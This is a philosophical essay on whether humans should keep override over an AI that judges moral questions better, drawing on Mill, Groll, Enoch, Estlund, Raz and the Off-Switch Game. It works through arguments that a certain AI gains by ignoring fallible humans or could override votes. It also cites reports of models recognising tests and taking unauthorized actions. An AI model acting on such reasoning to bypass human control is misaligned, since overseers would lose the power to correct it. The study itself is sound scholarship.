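# Human moral self-determination as a reason to keep override over an AI that judges better

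## Override, a correct AI, and reasons that do not depend on results

Most people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) agree that humans should keep the power to stop or reverse an AI system's decisions. The usual reason is that the AI may be wrong. Its makers may have given it bad goals, or it may lack some fact that a person has. Philosophers can test how much the case for override depends on that reason by supposing that an AI judges moral questions better than people do, and even that it gets them right. Would humans still have a reason to keep the last word?

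One candidate reason for keeping override, whatever the results, is moral self-determination, which means that humanity decides for itself what to value and how to live by it. Its defenders think humanity would lose something by living under an AI's direction, even if that direction were flawless and people lived well. They draw on old arguments about paternalism, democracy and freedom. Critics answer that self-determination is a luxury, and that it is hard to defend when human mistakes harm animals or future people.

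### Holding an override and using it

Override is a standing human power to stop or reverse an AI's decision, which is stronger than the power to advise. For example, a hospital committee has override if it can block an AI's allocation of donor organs, but not if it can only file comments that the AI reads and may disregard.

A reason to hold the power of override may not be a reason to use it. Someone could think that humanity ought to hold override over a correct AI and also that every actual use of it would be a mistake. People think this way about other powers. For example, many citizens who want voters to be able to throw out a good government would be sorry to see them do it.

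### Two kinds of reason

A reason is instrumental when it depends on the good results of acting on it. The reason to take a painkiller, for instance, disappears if the pill doesn't work. An intrinsic (or non-instrumental) reason doesn't depend on such results. For example, many people believe they should keep a promise to a friend who has since died, though the friend will never know and nobody gains. Intrinsic reasons needn't be strong, and a large enough benefit to the living might justify breaking the promise.

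Some instrumental reasons for override do not depend on AI error. People who never decide anything may lose the ability to decide, and a population might revolt against rule by machines however well the machines ruled. But these are still results, and an AI that is right about moral questions has already taken them into account. If humans have any other reason to keep override, it is probably intrinsic.

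What "right" means here depends on what morality is. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would choose. Slavery was wrong in 1700 even where everybody approved of it. For a realist, an AI could be better than people at ethics roughly as it could be better at astronomy. (Realism doesn't guarantee that a more intelligent system would find the moral truths, or care about them once it had.)

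According to constructivism, moral truths are fixed by what agents accept, or would accept, from a suitable practical standpoint or procedure. People can still be wrong about morality, since they can misjudge what they would accept on proper reflection, and an AI might do better at working this out. But it would be working out facts about agents like them.

### Why the usual case fades

Consider only the cases where humans and the AI disagree. Let p be the chance that the AI is right in such a case, g the gain from overriding a wrong decision, and l the loss from overriding a right one. Humans who override gain g with probability 1 − p and lose l with probability p, so the corrective value of using override is

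(1 − p)g − pl.

If g and l are both 100, using override is worth +40 when p is 0.3, −80 when p is 0.9, and −100 when p is 1.

Here p is the probability that the AI is right when it and humans disagree, not its overall accuracy. Suppose the AI answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, humans answer 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 5.9% of questions, and the AI will be right in about 84% of those disagreements. A use of override is then worth about −68, even though the humans are usually right.

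Advocates of human oversight would reasonably object to setting g equal to l, because a wrong decision by a powerful AI might be catastrophic, while blocking a right one often causes only some delay. If g is 10,000 and l is 100, override has a positive value until p reaches about 0.99. This is a good argument for keeping override over an AI that is very reliable but not always correct. But at p = 1, the value of override is −l, however large g is.

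The formula counts only the effects of using override, so by this account people who hold the power over a correct AI and never use it neither lose nor gain anything. The stipulation must also include that people know the AI is correct. If it's correct but they can't tell, the p they have to act on stays below 1, and the ordinary case for override is unaffected.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, made the same point from the machine's side. In their model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether some action would be good or bad for her. It can act at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait, leaving her free to press the off switch. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two options.

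If the human is rational, she presses the switch exactly when the action is bad for her. Waiting then blocks bad actions and still allows good ones, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, and zero when the robot is certain. If the robot is certain and the human sometimes errs, the robot does better by ignoring her.

In a toy case, the action is worth either +100 or −100 to the human, and we can compare a human who never errs with one who gives the wrong answer one time in five.

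| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Δ, human never errs | Δ, human errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +40 | +20 |
| 0.9 | +10 | −10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −20 |

For a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot stands to learn from her, and the second is the loss her interference would cause if it were random. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, so if the human is fallible, the second eventually becomes larger. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler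 to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

Designers could build the robot to stay unsure forever, but it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants keeps waiting for permission it doesn't need.

In the game, a human who permits a good action receives exactly the same payoff as a human whom the robot bypasses to do the same thing, so having the say adds nothing to the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were studying incentives and didn't need a term for its intrinsic value. But because their model leaves that value out, it can't count against an intrinsic reason for override.

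### Narrowly correct and fully correct

The stipulation that the AI is correct can be read in two ways. A narrowly correct AI is right about every moral question except, possibly, what human self-determination is worth. A fully correct AI is right all things considered, including about what self-determination is worth.

Suppose a narrowly correct AI knows how much wealth a country should leave to later generations, and the citizens vote to leave less. The AI may be wrong to think it should impose the right amount anyway, because that depends partly on the value of the citizens deciding for themselves, which is the one thing the AI may have misjudged. The citizens can accept all of the AI's conclusions about savings and still argue that it should not override their vote.

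Against a fully correct AI they have no such argument. If it concludes that it should impose the figure, then it should, and the same goes if it concludes that humans should give up override altogether. But this follows from the stipulation that the AI is correct, and it doesn't show that humans should defer. Nobody has yet shown that a fully correct AI would reach those conclusions, and if self-determination matters a great deal, such an AI might respect it unprompted. "The AI is always right" can therefore be read as leaving the value of self-determination open or as settling it, and an argument that shifts from the first reading to the second is invalid.

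### How far this is from present fact

Current evidence is very far from showing that an AI judges better than people do. The best public evidence about current models concerns the more modest question of whether they have harmful aims that their makers didn't intend, which the field calls misalignment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. It also conceded that they might recognise tests more often than it believed.

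METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

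The reviewers were reassured mainly by AI's lack of ability, and that reassurance hardly applies to an AI stipulated to judge moral questions better than humans do. There are also signs of trouble with AI models' judgement. After several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning", a bad trait in a moral authority, as one of the causes.

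The best-known result on moral judgement itself concerns how people perceive moral expertise. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reported that Americans preferred a language model's moral justifications to those of a representative sample of their fellow citizens. A harder test compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. In this test, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

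Newer models might well score higher than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but it isn't clear what a higher score would prove. The raters had no answer key, so they were reporting which advice struck them as correct. If they share a moral blind spot, they will like advice that shares it. A correct AI would presumably tell people some things they found repugnant, as abolitionists once did, and so it might score lower than GPT-4o in this experiment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American to be skeptical of such findings, given how hard the column's questions are. Style may also affect the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to a similar experiment that compared ChatGPT-4 with university undergraduates, attributes the model's advantage to the way it writes.

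It is also unclear where an answer key to moral questions would come from. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist's verdicts on training cases. The program couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it could approximate one ethicist, and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks.

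### The reasons AI companies give for oversight

Anthropic's main reason for keeping override is instrumental. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduces the document setting out the values and behaviour it trains Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even above its ethics, during the current period of AI development, because current models can have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This reason corresponds to the (1 − p)g term. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) adds that Claude should be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. That reason would still apply if Claude became correct, but only until people could verify that it was. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will be willing to cede power in a world that continues to be shaped by many hands. This comes closer to an intrinsic reason, since it doesn't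 obviously depend on anyone being wrong.

OpenAI leans further that way. The October 2025 version of its rulebook for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes a red-line principle that humanity should be in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The principle doesn't mention error. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. OpenAI values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", and it doesn't want to adjudicate morality so broadly. The worry about adjudicating concerns the company's standing to do so, and a company could have that worry even if it were sure its moral views were right. But the passage is about people giving instructions to a product, which is a different case from humanity keeping a veto over an AI that judges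 better than it does. One can also value autonomy either for its own sake or because people tend to do better when others leave them alone.

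## Anti-paternalism: the right to decide about one's own life

Medicine already gives people a final say that doesn't depend on their judging well. The rule of informed consent lets a single patient with no expertise veto some treatments that many physicians recommend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Overruling her would be paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin defines in the same encyclopedia's *Paternalism* as interfering with people against their will on the ground that this will make them better off or protect them from harm. Anti-paternalists think she holds the veto because the decision is hers.

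They could extend the same reasoning to humanity and AI:

1. A competent person has the final say over her own affairs.
2. She doesn't lose this authority when someone else knows better.
3. Humanity stands to a superior AI as such a person stands to a wiser adviser.
4. So humanity keeps the final say over its own affairs.

The second premise already grants that the adviser knows better, so the argument doesn't depend on any error by the AI.

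### How much of Mill's case depends on error

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of the first two premises in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, but even the wisest can claim only "freedom to point out the way". Under this principle, an AI would be allowed to give people any amount of advice about how to live, but not to make them follow it.

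Much of Mill's support for the principle is instrumental. He thinks the strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct is that the public will probably interfere wrongly. He also says that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and that the power to compel others corrupts whoever holds it. These arguments don't apply to an AI that judges correctly, knows people's circumstances and doesn't become corrupt.

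Mill also values choice because he thinks people develop judgement and moral feeling only by choosing, just as they develop muscles only by using them. Someone might follow a good path without these faculties, but Mill asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He imagines automatons that build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss.

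That argument doesn't depend on anyone making an error, but it supports override less than it seems to. Mill's automatons replace people rather than govern them, and a person can exercise her judgement while someone else keeps the power to stop her. For example, a learner driver makes many choices in a car whose instructor has a second brake pedal, and probably learns faster because of it.

Mill comes closest to an intrinsic reason when he writes that a person's way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode". But he then compares lives to coats, which fit only if they are made to measure or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from. An AI that knew each person well enough would be excellent at choosing a life to fit them. Mill also says he treats utility as the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions and makes no use of abstract right.

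In his earlier article *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one utilitarian and one from the absolute value of free choice. The utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interference. Defending a human's right to override an AI that is correct would require the argument from free choice, which Mill developed much less.

### Whose decision it is

Later philosophers developed the anti-paternalist view by separating the authority to decide from the quality of the decision. Joel Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, compared an autonomous person to a sovereign state. Sovereignty means having the final say over a matter, whether or not one decides well. On his view, a person keeps authority over her own life even if someone else would run it better, just as a country keeps its independence even if a neighbour would govern it better.

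Feinberg allowed an exception for choices that aren't really the person's own. Richard Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's earlier conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is. If a woman is about to step onto a bridge she doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn her, a bystander may hold her back. Once she understands the danger, she may cross. An AI could likewise delay a human decision until people had heard the facts.

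This exception covers the woman who hasn't heard about the bridge, but not someone who has listened to the reasons and still cares about the wrong things. A critic could object that if there are moral facts, people who disagree with a correct AI are always ignorant of something, so perhaps none of their mistakes is fully voluntary. But by that reasoning, a hospital could treat every refusal on mistaken religious grounds as nonvoluntary, and patients could refuse treatment only when they were right.

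For Seana Shiffrin, paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one person's judgement for another's. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Daniel Groll, 2012) quotes her view that behaviour can be paternalist if its motive is simply that the paternalist "knows better than the agent" about something the agent has authority to do herself, even if the paternalist isn't trying to benefit her. An AI might overrule people without trying to benefit them, for example by taking over the writing of a country's constitution purely because it would write a better one. That isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, but it could be by Shiffrin's. Her account explains why it is insulting to overrule people within their authority, but not how far that authority extends, so it applies to this example only if the constitution is the citizens' to write.

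Groll explains such authority by comparing two patients who refuse a feeding tube they need to survive. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands his situation and doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl is confused, can't grasp the risks and benefits, and has never been competent to make such decisions, so someone else has to decide for him. That person might decide against the tube because forcing it on Carl would do more harm than good. Carl's will would then settle the matter by being the weightiest consideration about what is good for him, which Groll calls being "substantially decisive". Bob's will should be "structurally decisive", meaning that once Bob has refused, his doctor should stop weighing whether the surgery would be good for him.

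The doctor can do what Bob wants and still fail to respect his right to decide. Suppose she weighs everything, including how much it matters to Bob to get his way, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could reasonably protest that the decision wasn't hers to make. She followed his wishes because they were his, but she still treated him like Carl by making the decision herself.

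An AI might do the same with human votes. If it follows each vote because it calculates that people are better off getting their way, they have no override, since it would overrule them whenever the calculation came out differently. A correct AI might never actually overrule them, but they would still be in Carl's position. To be in Bob's, they need a power that doesn't depend on the AI's assessment of what is good for them.

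Groll also explains how Bob can keep his authority even when his doctor judges better. It makes sense to tell someone, "I know no good will come of what you demand, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it," but not, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it." Similarly, a human vote against a correct AI is no evidence that the AI is wrong, but it may still be a demand that the AI ought to obey.

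This leaves the question of why anyone has such authority. One possibility is that giving patients a veto does good overall, perhaps because doctors misjudge what patients care about or would abuse the power to compel them. If that is the whole justification, it may not apply to doctors who never err, in which case humans would have no such claim against an AI that judges correctly. Feinberg rejects this kind of justification. Groll takes no side. He admits he hasn't explained why it is wrong to overrule a competent person who really is about to choose badly, and he thinks an explanation would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

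### Sovereignty and non-alienation

David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that the word "autonomy" covers two different things people value, sovereignty and non-alienation. Non-alienation means living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, whoever makes the decisions.

Enoch separates them with the example of patients who will die without a blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose religious objection to transfusions is central to who she is. Another is afraid of needles, but he sees the fear as something to overcome and doesn't want it to govern what he does. In one version of each case, the patient is conscious and refuses. In the other, the patient arrives unconscious, and doctors know only that he or she would have refused.

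| Patient | Would a transfusion violate sovereignty? | Would it violate non-alienation? |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Scientist, conscious | Yes | Yes |
| Patient afraid of needles, conscious | Yes | No |
| Christian Scientist, unconscious | No | Yes |
| Patient afraid of needles, unconscious | No | No |

Enoch thinks doctors may treat an unconscious patient who fears needles. He finds it more troubling to treat an unconscious Christian Scientist, even though she hasn't refused treatment either, because doing so violates something central to her.

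A correct AI could secure non-alienation without giving anyone an override. It would know people's deep commitments, including those they are too tired or weak-willed to live by, and it could help them live by these more faithfully than they would alone. Someone who cared only about non-alienation should welcome this help, even when it went against her expressed wishes. She could object if the AI imposed correct values that she didn't share, but the AI could meet that objection by deciding differently, without letting her decide.

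It can't secure her sovereignty in this way, because she is sovereign only if she has the last word. Enoch makes the same point about governments. A dictatorship that rules in line with everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship if the people it governs have no say, and the fact that they would have consented under better conditions doesn't give them one. So of the two values, only sovereignty supports keeping an override over a correct adviser.

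Sovereignty can matter even when the decision is trivial. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk and insists. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though the choice isn't central to his life. He can make this complaint without disputing her view of what salt does to him.

An AI can respect human sovereignty without taking every human decision literally. If a composer seems to have made a slip in a score, correcting it may respect her sovereignty, as Enoch allows, but not if she insists that it's no mistake. On the same basis, an AI could presumably correct a drafting error in a statute, but not change a clause the legislature endorses.

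In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) adds that none of this conflicts with moral realism, which he accepts. People can be subject to moral laws they had no part in making and still find value in authoring their own lives.

The weight of sovereignty on its own is less clear. In the table, sovereignty alone is at stake only for the conscious patient who fears needles, and Enoch isn't sure that treating him against his will would be wrong. If saving one life might justify overruling him, sovereignty alone may be a fairly weak reason when the stakes are high.

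Enoch also leaves open that sovereignty may matter only because it usually accompanies non-alienation. If so, an override would have nothing to protect when a correct AI already secured non-alienation. The salt example is some evidence against this, because the father objects even though nothing threatens to alienate him. It isn't conclusive, because people may have learned to resent interference when it threatened something they cared about, and may still resent it when it doesn't.

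### Whether bad choices are worth protecting

Joseph Raz holds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so a cruel act is no better for being freely chosen. This is a serious objection to keeping an override, because people who overrode a correct AI would be choosing badly, and on Raz's view their choice would gain no value from being their own. The AI could block only the bad options and leave people free to choose between good ones, such as spending a surplus on parks or on museums.

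The best reply is that the ability to choose badly may affect the value of choosing well. Suppose a novelist's contract lets her editor rewrite any page without her consent, and the editor has perfect taste and changes only the bad pages. The novelist wrote all the good pages, but each is in the book because the editor let it stand, and many writers would refuse the contract for that reason. If people similarly value deciding how their own lives go, then an override can make their good choices more fully their own, even though no particular use of it has any value.

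Raz could accept some of this. He counts independence from other people's coercion and manipulation among the conditions of autonomy. According to Enoch, Raz also thinks coercion can be bad even when it doesn't compromise autonomy as Raz understands it. But the reply supports keeping an override much more than it supports using one. People who know that the AI is right, and block it anyway, can't defend the resulting choice by saying that it was theirs.

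An anti-paternalist might answer instead that Raz is discussing the value of choices, while her own claim is about rights. People have a right to waste their own money, even if wasting it has no value. The distinction is fair, but Groll's question of why people should have the right remains unanswered.

### Decisions that concern other people

Many of the moral questions on which an AI might surpass humans are about how to treat others, and Mill's principle gives much less protection there. He thought society has jurisdiction over a person's conduct once it damages other people's interests. He knew that almost everything a person does affects somebody, so he limited this jurisdiction to breaches of a specific duty and to definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public. Society can put up with vaguer injuries, he thought, for the sake of freedom. For example, nobody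 should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

The citizens who vote to leave too little wealth to later generations mostly harm other people, so an AI that imposed the right figure wouldn't be protecting the voters from themselves. The same is true of laws that allow cruelty to animals. Mill's principle therefore doesn't rule out the AI's intervention, though there may be other objections to it, and the size of the harm to others matters. The principle would still protect choices about religion, art, work and which risks to take with one's own life. These choices matter a great deal, but they fall well short of everything humanity might want to decide for itself.

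Mill's principle also protects individuals from other humans. He imagines a mostly Muslim country that forbids everyone to eat pork, and argues that the only tenable objection is that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes. If an AI refused to enforce this ban and the majority used an override to force it to, Mill's principle would favour the AI's decision over the majority's. Anti-paternalism gives each person a veto over interference in her own life. Justifying a veto that humanity holds collectively takes a further argument, even if humanity counts as one self.

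The comparison between a group and a person works best when the group is unanimous. In one of Groll's examples, Eleanor owns a company and wants to ban trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good. She surveys the employees, who all oppose the ban, and then imposes it. Groll thinks this is wrong, although it would have been permissible to impose the ban to save money. Because the employees all agree, following their decision would not oppress a minority, but humanity is hardly ever unanimous.

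An AI might also overrule people for their own moral good. Dworkin opens his 1972 article with a remark by General Hershey, who ran the American military draft, that a fellow "should be compelled to become better". For Hershey, this included becoming more honest. Dworkin returned to this idea in *Moral Paternalism* (2005), which distinguishes it from legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is wrong.

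An AI that blocks a cruel law might do so to protect the victims, because cruelty is wrong, or to keep the legislators from becoming cruel people. Only the last reason is moral paternalism, because only then does the AI act for the legislators' sake. If doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, blocking the law might benefit them, much as taking a drunk man's car keys can save him from having killed someone. Compulsion can't always improve character, since a person who tells the truth only because an AI blocks her lies isn't honest. But an AI that judged correctly would know when compulsion helps, so people who objected to it would have to claim sovereignty over their own characters. That claim is plausible when a vice harms only the person who has it. When there are victims, the AI can justify blocking the law as a way to protect them, and the legislators' sovereignty over their own characters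 doesn't answer that justification.

### The comparison with children

Parents may overrule a small child for her own good, and hardly anyone calls this wrongful paternalism. An AI's judgement might be as far above an adult's as an adult's is above a small child's. If so, humanity may be more like the child than like the competent adult in the third premise.

Mill excluded children from his principle, and also what he called "backward states of society", whose people a despot could rightly rule if he improved them. Mill spent most of his career as an official of the East India Company, and the passage is a reminder that rulers find it convenient to regard their subjects as children. This is a good reason to distrust real rulers who make the comparison, since they may be mistaken or self-interested, but it doesn't apply to an AI that is neither.

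Mill's test for maturity helps the anti-paternalist. Under this test, liberty applies to people who have "the capacity of being guided to their own improvement by conviction or persuasion". This is a threshold, and adults don't fall below it because someone much cleverer arrives. If a wide enough gap in ability gave someone authority, ordinary adults would have to obey any sufficiently brilliant stranger.

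A threshold still needs a justification. Ben Schwan argues that neither concern for sovereignty nor concern for authenticity, which is close to Enoch's non-alienation, can alone explain why a patient's decision-making capacity matters to whether her choice should settle her treatment. A child owns her body as much as an adult does, so if sovereignty were only control over what one owns, it would be hard to see why she should have to wait for it.

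Groll's explanation makes the threshold depend on the decision. He compares Eleanor with Zella, another employer, who introduces the same ban on trans fats because her employees ask for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Zella does nothing wrong. On Groll's account, Eleanor goes wrong because she acts on the belief that her employees, who are capable of sound judgement, will fail to use that capacity. Carl lacks the capacity, so deciding for him doesn't disrespect him. Bob has it, so his doctor should accept his refusal even if she is right that he is judging badly.

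Whether humans would be like Bob or like Carl probably varies from question to question, just as patients with Alzheimer's disease can often make some decisions about their own care but not others. If an AI can explain its reasons well enough for people to weigh them, then people who reject its advice are like Bob, however much wiser the AI is. But some of its reasons may be beyond any human's understanding, even after years of explanation. On such a question people would lack the capacity for judgement rather than fail to use it, so Groll's account would give them no complaint if the AI decided.

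However, people may still be able to answer the simpler question of what is at stake in a decision, even when they can't reconstruct the AI's reasoning about it. Bob couldn't perform the surgery or follow all the physiology behind it, but he is competent to decide because he understands what he stands to gain and lose. This is more promising for questions about people's own lives than for questions where the AI has discovered a new moral consideration, since people might then be unable to grasp what is at stake at all.

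The comparison with parents also implies a time limit on an AI's authority. Parents' authority lapses as their children become able to decide for themselves, and good parents help them develop that ability. An AI with parental authority over humans would likewise have to help them develop the judgement they lacked and then hand decisions back. It could keep the final say permanently only on questions that people could never learn to judge.

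## Knowing best and having the right to rule

Laws bind even the citizens who voted against them. Each person's authority over her own life is therefore not enough to justify a people keeping the last word over an AI. The people also needs a claim to govern itself. Political philosophers usually test such claims against epistocracy, which is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. An AI that judged correctly would be a far better candidate than either group.

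### The expert/boss fallacy

David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better which ones those are, and this knowledge entitles them to rule. Critics often attack the second claim. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that many political questions are too complex for anyone to have robust expertise on them. That objection doesn't apply to an AI stipulated to be correct. Estlund grants the first two claims but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule.

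Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) uses Catholicism as an example. If being right were enough to give someone the right to rule, Catholics could rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true. And if Catholics were powerful enough, they would be the only ones who had to decide that it was true.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was answering, replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point against anyone who thinks majority rule needs no justification, but Estlund thinks it does need one. He accepts that the majority rules the minority on each vote. But he thinks that giving some citizens more power than others needs extra justification, because it subjects some people formally and permanently to certain others. Giving an AI a permanent final say would subject everyone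 to it in the same way.

Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the power to create a moral duty to obey by giving commands, and legitimacy is the moral permission to enforce them. Legitimacy requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, and he thinks a weaker requirement applies to authority. Crazy and vicious views aren't qualified, so a Nazi can't veto a law that protects minorities. But a qualified view can still be mistaken, so an atheist can object to coercion based on Catholic doctrine even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will".

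It may seem strange that a mistaken objection could defeat a correct decision. Estlund answers with an argument for compulsory Bible study:

1. Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance.
2. The state should use its force to have such truths taught in public schools.
3. So the state should use its force to have Christianity taught in public schools.

Even if the first premise is true, the argument fails if the second is false. The second is about how people may treat each other, which is a separate question from whether Christianity is true. An AI would need a premise of the same sort to justify enforcing even correct conclusions about taxes or euthanasia. A narrowly correct AI might be wrong about that premise. A fully correct AI would be right about it too, so if Estlund's requirement is true, such an AI would accept it and wouldn't infer a right to rule merely from being right.

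### Disagreeing with an AI that everyone knows is right

Estlund thinks no ranking of citizens by political wisdom could meet his requirement, because somebody could reasonably doubt it. A possible objection from a qualified point of view defeats the justification, even if nobody actually objects. In his exchange with Caplan, he suggested that educated people may share biases that researchers haven't yet learned to control for the way they now control for race, class and gender.

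That doubt is reasonable about economists, but not about an AI that everyone knows is correct. A person who doubted the AI despite conclusive evidence that it was correct would be like someone who distrusts a calculator that has never been wrong. It is hard to see why her doubt should count as qualified.

She would have a better case if the evidence were inconclusive, as it probably would be in practice, since there is no agreed set of correct answers to check a moral AI against. But she would then be making the ordinary case for override, which depends on doubt about whether the AI is right.

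Another objector might accept that the AI is right about everything it would enforce and still deny that this entitles it to rule. Estlund could hardly disqualify her, since he denies it too. But blocking the inference from expertise to power doesn't give her a positive reason for humans to keep the power, and Estlund's theory gives her little help in finding one. On his view, democracy is legitimate because it is the best way of reaching good decisions among the methods that are generally acceptable. If elections were only about fairness, he argues, we could toss a coin, which is just as fair and much cheaper. We want people's views to count because we expect them to do better than a coin toss. By that reasoning, if rule by a correct AI ever became acceptable to all qualified points of view, it would be preferable to democracy.

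Estlund's comparison with juries has the same limit. A jailer who knows that a properly convicted prisoner is innocent may not simply let him out, because the verdict has moral force even when it is wrong. An AI might similarly have a duty to leave a mistaken human vote standing. But Estlund thinks verdicts have this force partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. If there were a perfect test of guilt that everyone accepted, it would be odd to keep imprisoning people it had cleared.

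Estlund also faces the question of who decides which views are qualified. A sect could require acceptance only from its own members, and they might all accept that requirement. He concludes that an acceptability requirement has to be true, not just acceptable to the people it picks out. On this view, there is a fact about whose objections count, and a fully correct AI would know it. The AI might conclude that some objections to being ruled by it are qualified.

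Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, are more favourable to experts. They ask why the public rather than moral experts should decide which values AI systems follow, and argue that the case for the public depends on uncertainty. If people were certain what was right, they could justify coercion by showing that its demands were correct. Without that certainty, the justification has a gap that a democratic decision might fill.

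Inferring a right to rule from moral knowledge would be the expert/boss fallacy if the AI were only narrowly correct, since someone can be certain that eating meat is wrong without being certain that she may stop others from eating it. Steingrüber and Baum mean certainty about what one ought to do all things considered, which would also cover when to coerce, but only a fully correct AI has that. They end by favouring hybrids of expert judgement and public participation. They also observe that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily buy it another way, so a choice of differently aligned assistants would remove much of the problem. People living under a single AI government would not have that choice.

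A further difficulty is that people may be unable to follow the reasons of a far more capable AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited constitutional role, assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate, and applies six tests of good government. For structural reasons, the AI fails the tests of legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the last two failures, but that the first two call for new political theory.

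On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from incomprehensible reasoning. A diligent reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but nobody could tell whether an argument was acceptable if human minds couldn't follow it. Much of Rost's case is about people's inability to check the AI, which wouldn't matter if they already knew it was correct. Even then, they might reasonably reject a law whose only available justification was that it was right for reasons they would never understand. Patients do accept anaesthetics that nobody fully understands, but they consent to each operation separately and can refuse.

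### Authority as a service

Raz is more willing than Estlund to let knowledge confer authority. The problem, according to Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, is how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His solution, the service conception, is that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what they already have reason to do. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates it with Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine, and his doctor, Eboo. With one condition added from Raz's later work, the theory goes like this:

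1. Andy already has reason to take whichever drug will best help him recover, and Eboo's orders should be based on reasons like this one (the dependence thesis).
2. Andy will act on those reasons better if he follows Eboo's orders than if he picks a drug himself (the normal justification thesis).
3. The choice is one where it is better to get things right than to decide for oneself (the independence condition).
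4. Eboo therefore has authority over Andy about drugs, and Eboo's order replaces the reasons it was based on, so Andy shouldn't weigh it against them (the pre-emption thesis).

Some arithmetic supports the last step, though it may look too strong. Suppose Eboo answers 90% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, Andy answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions in 100, and Eboo will be right on 36 of those. If Andy always obeys, he acts correctly 90 times. If he follows his own opinion in a random half of the disagreements, he acts correctly 75 times.

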